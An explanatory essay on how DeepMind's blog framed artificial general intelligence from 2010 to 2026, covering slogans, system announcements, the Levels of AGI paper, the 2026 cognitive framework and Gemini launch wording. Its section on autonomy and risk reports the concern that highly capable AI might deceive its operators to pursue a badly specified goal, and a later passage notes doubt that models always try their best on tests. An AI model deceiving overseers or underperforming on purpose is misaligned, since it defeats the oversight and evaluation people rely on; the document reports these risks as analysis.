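# How the DeepMind blog has framed artificial general intelligence over time

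## From "solve intelligence" to AGI as a tool for science, 2010 to 2022

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 and would not disclose the price, which MrWeb, a trade news site, put at between $400 million and $500 million. The founders had a larger aim than the learning algorithms for e-commerce and games that MrWeb described. The laboratory, called Google DeepMind since a merger in 2023, now says it began with an approach to "building general AI systems". A fully general system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The laboratory has explained that goal to the public on its blog for more than a decade, and its wording has changed a good deal.

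AGI means, roughly, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, unlike narrow AI, which does one job well. That is DeepMind's wording from 2025; earlier posts often leave the term undefined. Hassabis's own definition is stricter. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he has "always" meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, since the brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. In 2015, however, International Business Times quoted him describing AGI as a process that "automatically converts unstructured information into actionable knowledge". He gave this description, which sounds rather like a search engine, while explaining how well DeepMind's mission fitted Google's.

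Legg did much to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence". Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of papers on human-level machine intelligence, and Legg, a former colleague, suggested the phrase. Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it had not caught on.

### Reading the record

DeepMind's early posts are on Google's research blog and on The Keyword, Google's main company blog. Later ones first appeared on deepmind.com and are now on deepmind.google. The move seems to have changed the texts little. For example, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019), which marked the start of the laboratory's tenth year, has the same body text on the old site and the current one. But pages do sometimes change after publication, and the November 2020 announcement of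 AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, now opens with a sentence about July 2022.

The dates of DeepMind's posts need more care than their wording. When Google DeepMind's feed, the machine-readable list of its posts, was generated in June 2026, it had 26 entries dated between 23 and 25 October 2025 and none dated July, August or September of that year. The 26 include the announcements of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and of Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds, but DeepMind had published both that summer. A post's own page is more reliable, but it can also be wrong. The page of Hassabis's *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands* shows 22 July 2022, but he refers in the text to AlphaFold's success of "last December", meaning 2020. The correct year is 2021, because DeepMind's partner EMBL-EBI announced the same release on 22 July 2021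 in *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*.

### The slogans

DeepMind's early website slogan was "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." The evidence for this is second-hand, from an undated company profile on Escape the City, a careers site. The profile mentions the sale to Google, so it dates from 2014 or later. A more ambitious version, "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", was in circulation by February 2016, when The Observer profiled Hassabis.

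DeepMind's dated posts described its mission in different ways. Hassabis wrote in March 2016 that the founders had wanted "general-purpose" AI that could learn on its own and eventually help society with its biggest problems. In October 2017 DeepMind described the mission as solving some of humanity's most important challenges, without saying how. By December 2018 the mission was to create "general purpose learning systems" that would help with scientific problems, and a year later Hassabis described it as answering the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". DeepMind's sponsor entry for ACL 2020, a language-technology conference, described the mission as building advanced AI "to expand our knowledge".

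The later slogan, "to solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity", appears in full in *Welcome to DeepMind*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted without a date. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), dated 27 July, is the first of DeepMind's major posts of these years to use a form of it. The blog New Savanna (2021) copied out the post's opening that same month, including the words "mission of solving intelligence to advance", so the phrase was not added later. A speaker biography for Hassabis's talk *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*, given after the 2021 AlphaFold release, also has the full wording.

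DeepMind's wording had changed from "make the world a better place" to "advance science". AlphaFold probably confirmed this direction rather than prompting it. Although the timing of the change would fit AlphaFold as the cause, the 2018 wording already pointed toward science, two years before AlphaFold's big result.

### "General-purpose" and AGI in the system announcements

DeepMind's first famous system was DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels, the available actions and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that it beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on over half. They called it a "general purpose learning agent" because the network design and settings were the same for every game. This is a modest sense of "general", since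 DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and skill at one did not carry over to another.

AlphaGo played Go by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. Two posts published on 27 January 2016 also described its methods as general-purpose: Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo* on The Keyword, and Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo* on Google's research blog. Both gave this as the reason they hoped the methods could be used outside games, but neither mentioned AGI.

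Seven weeks later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade, by four games to one in Seoul, and this time the post about the match used the term AGI. The post is on Google's blog, and Young's *Google DeepMind Creator Says "Everyone Was Surprised" A.I. Beat a Human* names Hassabis as its author. He called the win a small but significant step and wrote that "we're still a long way" from a machine flexible enough to learn every kind of intellectual task that people can do, which he called the hallmark of true AGI. In the same 2016 post he gave AGI a purpose, as a tool for problems "from climate change to disease diagnosis", and named no risks. His definition is close to the one he gave Manyika ten years later, which makes "always" a fairer claim than the 2015 quotation suggests.

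The next announcements dropped the term again. AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing against itself, and after three days it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) called the new design only "more general". AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, it won 155 and lost six. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that AI systems could master a specific skill and still fail when the task changed slightly.

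AlphaFold is a different case because it does only one thing, which is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At CASP, a blind test that biologists hold every two years, it reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 counts as competitive with laboratory methods. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) presents AI as a tool for discovery and does not discuss generality. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) did connect AlphaFold to DeepMind's broader aims, reporting that Hassabis had always treated the game victories as stepping stones to AI that helps people understand the world. The July 2021 post, which released more than 350,000 predicted structures, including those for nearly every human protein, does not mention AGI either. In it, Hassabis wrote that DeepMind's thesis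 had "always" been that AI could speed up science.

DeepMind published its post on open-ended play five days after that release. It had trained agents (AI systems that act towards a goal) in XLand, a simulated world that generates new games endlessly, and the agents could then play games they had never seen without further training. In this post "general" describes the trained agent, whereas in 2015 it had described the training method. Gato went further in May 2022, as a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. DeepMind called it a "generalist" agent.

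| Date | Post | Term for the general aim | Hoped-for uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2015 | Kumaran and Hassabis, Atari | "general purpose" | Google products, climate science, physics, medicine, genomics |
| Jan 2016 | Hassabis, AlphaGo | "general-purpose" | Climate modelling, disease analysis |
| Mar 2016 | Hassabis on Google's blog, AlphaGo | "general-purpose" and AGI | Climate change, disease diagnosis |
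| Oct 2017 | Silver and Hassabis, AlphaGo Zero | Neither | Protein folding, energy saving, new materials |
| Dec 2018 | Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero | "general purpose" | Complex scientific problems |
| Nov 2020 | DeepMind, AlphaFold | Neither | Drug design, environmental sustainability |
| Jul 2021 | Hassabis, AlphaFold database | Neither | Disease, antibiotic resistance, plastic pollution |
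| Jul 2021 | DeepMind, open-ended play | "generally capable" | New games without retraining |

A handful of headline posts suggest that DeepMind seldom used the term AGI when announcing a result, though they cannot show how often the whole blog used it. Perhaps a claim about a Go program or a protein was easier to defend to scientists without mentioning AGI. Secrecy does not explain the omission, since Hassabis was talking to journalists about AGI in 2015. The habit did not last. In *From games to biology and beyond* (March 2026), Hassabis described AlphaGo as still informing work "on the path to" AGI.

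### Kavukcuoglu's case for AGI, November 2021

In November 2021 AGI appeared in a headline. *Real-world challenges for AGI* (Kavukcuoglu, 2021) summarises a talk that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been DeepMind's vice-president of research, gave that September at a forum at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. He says that people who imagine a world with AGI tend to picture robots, and he thinks they should picture solutions to society's most intractable problems. His main example is climate change.

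He then divides AI research into work on prediction models, which learn how a domain such as the weather is likely to develop, and control models, which choose actions within a domain. He argues that a path to AGI needs algorithms for both. DeepMind has a climate-related project for each.

The prediction project forecasts rainfall. Working with the Met Office, Britain's weather service, DeepMind trained a generative model, of the kind that produces images and video clips, on weather data. Given 20 minutes of observations, the system generates several possible sequences of radar maps and predicts heavy rain over the next 90 minutes. Kavukcuoglu expects this to help forecasters who advise emergency services, energy managers and the people who run flood warnings.

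His example of control is nuclear fusion, which would supply clean energy if anyone could keep the superheated plasma stable for long enough. DeepMind worked with the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, to build a controller that manipulates the plasma's shape at 10,000 interactions per second. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. He notes that the algorithms originally came from robotics, which is slightly at odds with his dismissal of robots in the opening.

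Kavukcuoglu argues that progress on AGI will help with climate change, and that working on climate change will "advance the science of AGI itself". The first claim is a prediction. His weather and fusion examples give the second less support than it needs. Neither system is general. He believes fusion calls for a general algorithm that can handle many components at once, but the result he reports covers only one, the plasma's shape. Both projects do use a technique from another domain, applying video methods to weather and robotics methods to plasma, but human researchers made the transfer. Kavukcuoglu himself lists transfer among the AGI problems still to solve, alongside causality and efficient learning.

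Kavukcuoglu ends by saying that as algorithms become more general they will solve more real problems, gradually contributing to "a system that one day will help solve everything else, too". This echoes DeepMind's old slogan, but the slogan had the company solving intelligence before everything else, whereas Kavukcuoglu has it solving problems involving rain and plasma now and reaching AGI gradually through that work. His version better suits a laboratory that already has useful products to show, and it makes AGI sound continuous with ordinary applied science.

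He presents AGI as something that is coming and will be good for the climate, but he doesn't define it, say when it will arrive beyond "one day", or mention any risks. Hassabis had given at least a rough definition and date in 2016. A short summary of a talk to scientists is not the obvious place for a risk assessment, and DeepMind kept a separate blog for safety research. Still, someone who read only this post would not have learned that AGI might carry risks.

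### What outsiders made of DeepMind's aims in 2021

Two months earlier, in *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?*, Kahn (2021) had told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter that AGI was DeepMind's "stated goal" and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested billions in the laboratory. He judged DeepMind's XLand project a concrete, though small, step towards AGI. Max Jaderberg, who led the project, told him that researchers should stop chasing the best possible performance in one narrow domain and accept weaker results across many. Kahn also suggested that reaching AGI was somewhat beside the point for big technology companies, because pursuing it attracted talent and produced narrow AI they could sell. He wrote that AGI could be years or decades away, or might never arrive.

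Readers who worried about AI safety found the same result more alarming. One, writing online when the XLand paper appeared, thought it was a proof of concept for goal-directed AGI, comparable to OpenAI's first GPT language model. This reader expected something like the far stronger GPT-3 after two more papers and much more computing power. Others thought this was exaggerated. They pointed out that the laws of physics in XLand never changed and that the formal language for setting goals was very simple, so the agents faced less novelty than the number of games implied. In some tasks, the agents seemed to try things more or less at random until something worked.

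The paper also included failures. In one test, the agents had to build a ramp across a chasm. They fell in and stayed there, having never encountered a place in training that they could not escape.

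## The 2023 merger and the attempt to define and measure AGI

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Research's Brain team, whose researchers had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all large language models. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which announced the merger in a post that mostly reproduces his note to staff. He recalled that in 2010 many people had thought general AI was "a farfetched science fiction technology" that was decades away. He wrote that "in the coming years" AI, "and ultimately AGI", could drive one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history.

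Kavukcuoglu had offered only "one day" in 2021, so the time phrase is new. It is a weaker forecast than it looks, because "ultimately" leaves room for AGI to arrive well after the rest, and Hassabis did not define AGI either. The remark about 2010 hints at more, since it suggests that the doubters had been wrong. (Only 13 years had passed, so they could still turn out to be right about the decades.)

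The emphasis on products and speed is also new. Kavukcuoglu's examples were a rainfall forecast and a fusion experiment, whereas Hassabis promised "AI research and products" for billions of people and added a vice-president of product, Eli Collins, to his leadership team. He wrote that the merger would "get to that future faster" and that this called for greater speed and simpler decisions. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, which may explain the hurry, though Hassabis did not mention it. He promised to build general AI "safely and responsibly" but did not name a risk. The note dwells on management, as a note about a reorganisation naturally would, but the laboratory chose to publish it as its public announcement.

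Much of the 2023 wording was still on Google DeepMind's About page in November 2026. The sentence about the coming years was almost unchanged, but without "social, economic and scientific". "Transform industries" had become "transform work", and AI research that was "advancing exponentially" in 2023 was now "delivering extraordinary advances". The page no longer mentioned getting there faster. Because "the coming years" never had a date attached, the phrase referred to a later period in 2026 than it had in 2023.

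### The "Levels of AGI" paper

In November 2023, eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, tried to define AGI in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They started from nine existing definitions and criticized several, including Legg's. He had described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which left open which tasks and which people. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, had proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million. Morris and colleagues objected that a target of pure profit might make the system pursue the wrong goal. They also disagreed with two researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who held that the best chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

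From this review they drew six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** What matters is what a system can do. It need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. **Generality and performance.** A system has to handle a wide range of tasks and also do them well.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Physical skills add to a system's generality, but AGI does not require them. It does require metacognition, such as the ability to learn new tasks or to know when to ask for help.
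4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system counts once it has shown that it can do the work, even if the law or its makers' caution keeps it out of use.
5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should consist of real-world tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically.
6. **The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.** Progress comes in stages, like the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars.

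The second and sixth principles led to a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples below reflect the researchers' judgement in 2023, which they called approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
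|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing the tasks) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
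| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, and it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made it an "Emerging AGI" overall. They placed AlphaFold at the top of the narrow column because it does its single task better than the world's leading scientists.

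DeepMind's most famous systems, including AlphaGo, are all narrow under this scheme. In January 2016 Hassabis and Silver called AlphaGo's methods "general-purpose". Both descriptions can be true, because the 2016 posts were about what the methods might be used for, while the grid is about what the finished system can do. The grid therefore doesn't support reading "general-purpose" as a sign that AlphaGo was well on the way to AGI.

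The name of Level 1, "Emerging AGI", caused a different confusion. The Decoder's headline *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* is accurate but easy to misread. Morris and colleagues thought that Level 2, "Competent AGI", best matched what most people had meant by AGI, and they wrote that no public system had reached it. But because they put "AGI" in the names of general Levels 1 to 4, people could use the same table to claim either that AGI had arrived or that it had not.

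### Autonomy and risk

A separate scale, from 0 to 5, describes how much a system does on its own. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and at Level 2 it is a consultant that contributes when asked, for example by summarising documents. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at Level 4 an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and at Level 5 a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues argue that better capabilities "unlock" higher levels of autonomy without making them compulsory, so a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant.

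"Levels of AGI" links each kind of AI use to different risks. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills by relying on it. AI used as an expert could cause mass job losses, and fully autonomous agents bring risks of misalignment (AI pursuing a goal its makers did not intend) and concentration of power. At the lower performance levels, most of the danger comes from people misusing AI. Extreme risks, including threats to human survival, are most likely to emerge at the top two levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. The merger note and Kavukcuoglu's 2021 post contained no comparable account of risk.

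### Later versions, and the blog

The paper changed a little over the next two years. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) added "Position" to the front of the title when the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it, marking it as an argument about how the field should proceed. In a version dated September 2025, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". They took the new name from DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper, a plan for AGI at that level, and said the name described the level better.

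The 2025 version does not update the ratings. It still gives September 2023 as the time of writing, places ChatGPT at Level 1 and describes autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". At least one system must have been added later, because the table includes Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023. The table therefore records a judgement about the models of 2023 rather than DeepMind's current view of chatbots.

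The framework reached the blog late, and it does not seem to have had a post of its own. On 19 July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) previewed the more than 80 papers its teams would present at ICML and described the framework paper in a short passage headed "Defining the path to AGI". The passage defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", which is almost exactly the paper's opening wording. It mentions performance, generality and autonomy, and a range of systems from "non-AI calculators to emerging AI models". It shows that the framework includes a scale, but leaves out the percentiles, the risks and where Google's own chatbot stood on the scale.

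By April 2025, Google had changed "most tasks" in the definition to "most cognitive tasks", in a short post on The Keyword about the safety paper (Google, 2025). The change fits the third principle and answers the objection that a system must be able to do physical tasks, such as cooking, to count as AGI.

### Levels without tests

The 2023 paper had no way to measure a system's percentile. Morris and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that "we do not propose a benchmark in this paper". They had not decided which tasks should count toward generality, what share of them a system had to pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They thought the required share would be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They wanted other organisations and disciplines to help choose the tasks, and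 they wanted a "living" test that people could keep adding to. This is reasonable, but without a benchmark, their rating of ChatGPT at Level 1 was an informed opinion.

Later critics have pointed to this gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares ways of defining AGI and credits the levels with making generality explicit and specifying exactly what role autonomy plays. A series of levels is also harder to shift than a single threshold for AGI. But the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully, and there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. Renaming Level 4 was a harmless revision, but changing a threshold would matter more, particularly if the laboratory's own model were close to it.

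Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that they proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. Their objection seems right, because the grid has performance levels from 0 to 5 but only two columns for generality, so a system that could do half of all office work would have no obvious place.

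*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes the framework among "purportedly deflationary" accounts of AGI, which start with seemingly neutral aims such as a shared language. The word "purportedly" has some justification, because the fifth principle calls for tasks that people value, and somebody has to decide which people and which tasks. Morris and colleagues had asked much the same question about Legg's definition.

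### The 2026 cognitive framework

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with a paper by 13 researchers, three of whom (Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe) had also co-written the 2023 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) begins by saying that despite all the discussion of AGI "there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward it", and describes the 2023 levels as "a first step".

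This is a substantial concession, because the 2023 paper had "Operationalizing Progress" in its title and its abstract offered a common language to "measure progress along the path to AGI". Two and a half years later, three of its authors said that nobody could yet measure that progress. They did not withdraw the levels, and they had admitted from the start that the tests were missing, so the concession weakens the title more than the argument. But the levels had so far worked only as a vocabulary. Two people could agree on what "Competent AGI" meant and still have no agreed way to find out whether a model had reached it.

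The new framework draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide intelligence into ten faculties, and does not use the levels. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues expect a system very weak in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks most people can do.

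They propose to measure the faculties in three stages:

1. Give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
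3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a "cognitive profile".

A profile can show that a system is far ahead of most people in reasoning but behind them in learning, which a single level would hide. But its percentiles now compare systems with adults who finished school, whereas the 2023 percentiles compared them with adults who had the relevant skill. For a specialised skill such as programming, this is a much lower standard.

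The kind of task has also changed. In 2023 Morris and colleagues asked for real-world tasks and warned that tests from psychology might not be valid for computers. The 2026 framework relies on tasks that isolate one faculty at a time, which are much closer to a psychologist's tests. Burnell and colleagues want both these tests and trials in actual use, because the tests can explain why a model fails and the trials show whether it is fit for a job. They also admit that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to machines, and that machines may have cognitive processes that people lack.

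The paper doesn't give a score at which a system becomes AGI. Even for a system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, it calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. It does say that a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" would mark a historic moment. That standard is close to Hassabis's own definition and stricter than the "most tasks" of 2023.

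### The contest for tests

The framework still lacked tests for much of what it described. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in areas such as metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good existing tests were public, so models might have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, published on The Keyword on 17 March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to fill these gaps through a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. The contest covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The two best entries in each area would win $10,000 apiece, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each.

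In the post, Burnell and Kelly describe AGI as a "key milestone" that could speed up scientific discovery and help with humanity's most pressing problems, much as Kavukcuoglu did. They name no risks and give no date for AGI. They say it is hard to know how close it is, which is more cautious than the phrase "in the coming years".

The results were due on 1 June, but Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a post about the winners. The fullest account comes from a poor source, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece that ends by recommending software platforms. It reports that the results came out on time and that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that Hacker News users complained that AI had written another winning entry. The piece does not identify the entry or give evidence beyond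 the complaints, and a test written by AI could still be good.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes zxsimon's Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games whose rules or goals change partway through. It won a prize for executive functions. In one game, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", and kept building. In another, a simplified battle between creatures, the model Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn, then wasted about ten more turns rechecking the bad ones. All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial.

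These are vivid failures of planning, but five testers are far from a representative sample of adults. zxsimon also doubts that models always try their best in a test, and writes that a good test should either closely match real use or give stable results across many prompts and contexts. By this account, Turn Bench does neither. The contest produced at least one clever test, but a prize-winning entry could still fall well short of what stages one and two of the framework require.

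On 24 November 2026, Kelly announced another test, a set of 544 prompts presented as a test of reliability (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions are simple, everyday ones, meant to show whether a model gets them right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Morris and colleagues had also required reliability in 2023, when they refused to count chatbots as AGI because the chatbots' answers were not reliably correct. The exam comes with a three-week, $50,000 contest to find more tasks that the leading models get wrong.

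## AGI in the Gemini launches and research posts, 2023 to 2026

Google launched Gemini, now its main family of AI models, on 6 December 2023, a month after Morris and colleagues published their levels of AGI. The launch post, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), does not mention AGI. It contains a short note from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and a much longer text from Hassabis. Hassabis called Gemini the "most capable and general model" the company had built. He wrote that DeepMind had long wanted AI that felt less like a smart piece of software and more like "an expert helper or assistant".

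The charts in the Gemini launch post compare the model with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and much of the text is about Google products that would use Gemini. There was material for a grander claim. The largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from physics to law, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. Pichai called Gemini the first realisation of the vision behind Google DeepMind, and eight months earlier Hassabis's merger note had named AGI as the eventual aim of that vision.

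The next launch, in February 2024, was similar. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Gemini 1.5 could take in up to a million tokens (the small units into which a model divides its input) at once, enough for an hour of video or more than 700,000 words. Given a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, the model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person working from the same material. Morris and colleagues had made learning new skills a requirement for a general system, so this was a natural place to mention AGI, but Hassabis wrote instead about making AI "more helpful for billions of people over the coming years". The merger note had used the phrase "over the coming years" for AI "and ultimately AGI".

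In May 2024, *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model* (Hassabis, 2024) introduced Project Astra, a prototype that the post's summary line calls a "vision for the future of AI assistants". The helpful assistant was therefore a theme of the launches well before AGI returned to them.

### From the last sentence to the first

AGI returned in December 2024, at the end of *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024), which presented the model as a basis for agents. One agent, Project Mariner, works inside a web browser. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of real tasks on websites, though Hassabis admitted that it was slow and not always accurate. Another, Jules, writes code under a developer's supervision. After these examples and a long passage on safety, Hassabis wrote that the team looked forward to exploring what was now possible "as we build towards AGI". The phrase presents AGI as the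 goal but does not claim that Gemini 2.0 had brought it any closer.

In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), posted on 18 November 2025, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu began their part with the words "Today we're taking another big step on the path toward AGI". They did not define AGI or explain what made the model a step towards it. The rest of their part mixes test scores with household uses. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by subject specialists, and stayed on task through a simulated year of running a vending-machine business. It could also turn handwritten family recipes into a cookbook. The letters "AGI" appear only once more, in the name of the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Pichai's note at the top of the post does not use the term and describes the aim as making AI "truly helpful for everyone".

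The word "another" implies earlier big steps, which is a little odd because none of the launch posts for Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 had described its model as a step towards AGI.

### The launches that break the pattern

In those posts, AGI is absent at first, then appears in the last sentence, and later in the opening one. Other launches do not follow this pattern.

In March 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced a "thinking model", which works through a problem before it answers. The model led a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots, and it scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, the best score for a model without outside tools. Kavukcuoglu did not mention AGI and ended with "the goal of making our AI more helpful", wording similar to that of the 2024 posts.

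The term returned two months later in Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, which uses it once, in the second paragraph, where the company describes itself as "working to invent the next big breakthroughs necessary for" AGI. SiliconANGLE's *With a flurry of new model features, Google outlines plan* (2025) reports that Hassabis set out this vision at I/O, Google's yearly developer conference. Google argues that AGI needs new breakthroughs, so DeepMind is turning Gemini into a "world model", a system that can simulate how parts of the world behave and use the simulation to plan. A world model would in turn make possible an assistant that understands the user's situation and acts on any device. Google presents AGI as the purpose of the research, but the benefit it promises readers is help with "mundane admin".

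The clearest exception is Gemini 3.5, from May 2026, because it came after Gemini 3 and had more to do with agents. In one demonstration in Google's *Gemini 3.5*, two agents coded a playable game from the AlphaZero paper in six hours. Banks and software companies were trying the model on work that had taken people weeks. The post, which Google's Japanese blog lists under Kavukcuoglu's name, does not mention AGI. The company was still willing to talk about AGI at the conference where it launched the model, however. Hassabis told the audience there that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

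Gemini 4 is harder to classify. On 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense", and Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) opened it to the public on 13 October. Neither post mentions AGI in its title or summary line, but that proves little, because the Gemini 3 post doesn't either. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a detailed news summary of the October post, covers prices, safety results and a robot playing a beanbag-throwing game, but does not mention AGI. A summary of that length would probably have included an opening as bold as Gemini 3's, though it could easily have left out a closing phrase like Gemini 2.0's.

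| Launch or post | Signed by | Uses of "AGI" | Position | What the model is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, Dec 2023 | Pichai, Hassabis | None | – | An expert helper or assistant |
| Gemini 1.5, Feb 2024 | Pichai, Hassabis | None | – | More helpful AI that can handle very long inputs |
| Gemini 2.0, Dec 2024 | Hassabis (edition of 12 December) | One | Last sentence | Agents that complete tasks |
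| Gemini 2.5, Mar 2025 | Kavukcuoglu | None | – | Complex problems, coding |
| Universal assistant, May 2025 | Hassabis | One | Second paragraph | Everyday tasks on any device |
| Gemini 3, Nov 2025 | Pichai, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu | One, plus a benchmark's name | First sentence of the main text | Learning, building and planning "anything" |
| Gemini 3.5, May 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | None | – | Agents and coding for businesses |
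| Gemini 4 Argon, Sept and Oct 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | None in titles or summary lines | – | Coding, office work, cyber defence |

The posts that mention AGI use the term only once each, so the whole change involves just a few words. Their position still matters because nearly all readers see the first sentence of a long product announcement, but many never reach the last.

### World models as a reason

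The Gemini 3 post calls the model a step towards AGI without giving a reason. DeepMind has a better case for linking its work on simulated worlds to AGI. Hassabis told Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world", and suggested that a system might plan in pictures rather than in text, as people sometimes do. Genie 3, the 2025 system that generates virtual worlds, is a world model of the kind the universal-assistant post describes. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as writing that building such models "has always been the plan" for reaching AGI, and traces the idea to the simulation games he worked on as a teenager.

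This argument is compatible with the 2023 levels, which did not require AGI to have physical skills, because understanding how a cup falls is different from being able to catch one. The word "always" is partly fair. DeepMind's agents had been learning inside simulated environments since the Atari games of 2015, but programmers had written the rules of those games and of XLand. A world model has to learn such rules, which is a different and harder project.

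By 2025, Google was also linking AI benchmarks to AGI. It advertised a podcast in which Hassabis discussed Genie 3 and Game Arena, a series of game contests for AI models on Kaggle. The advertisement described Game Arena as a benchmark for "driving the industry closer to" AGI.

### AlphaGo, ten years later

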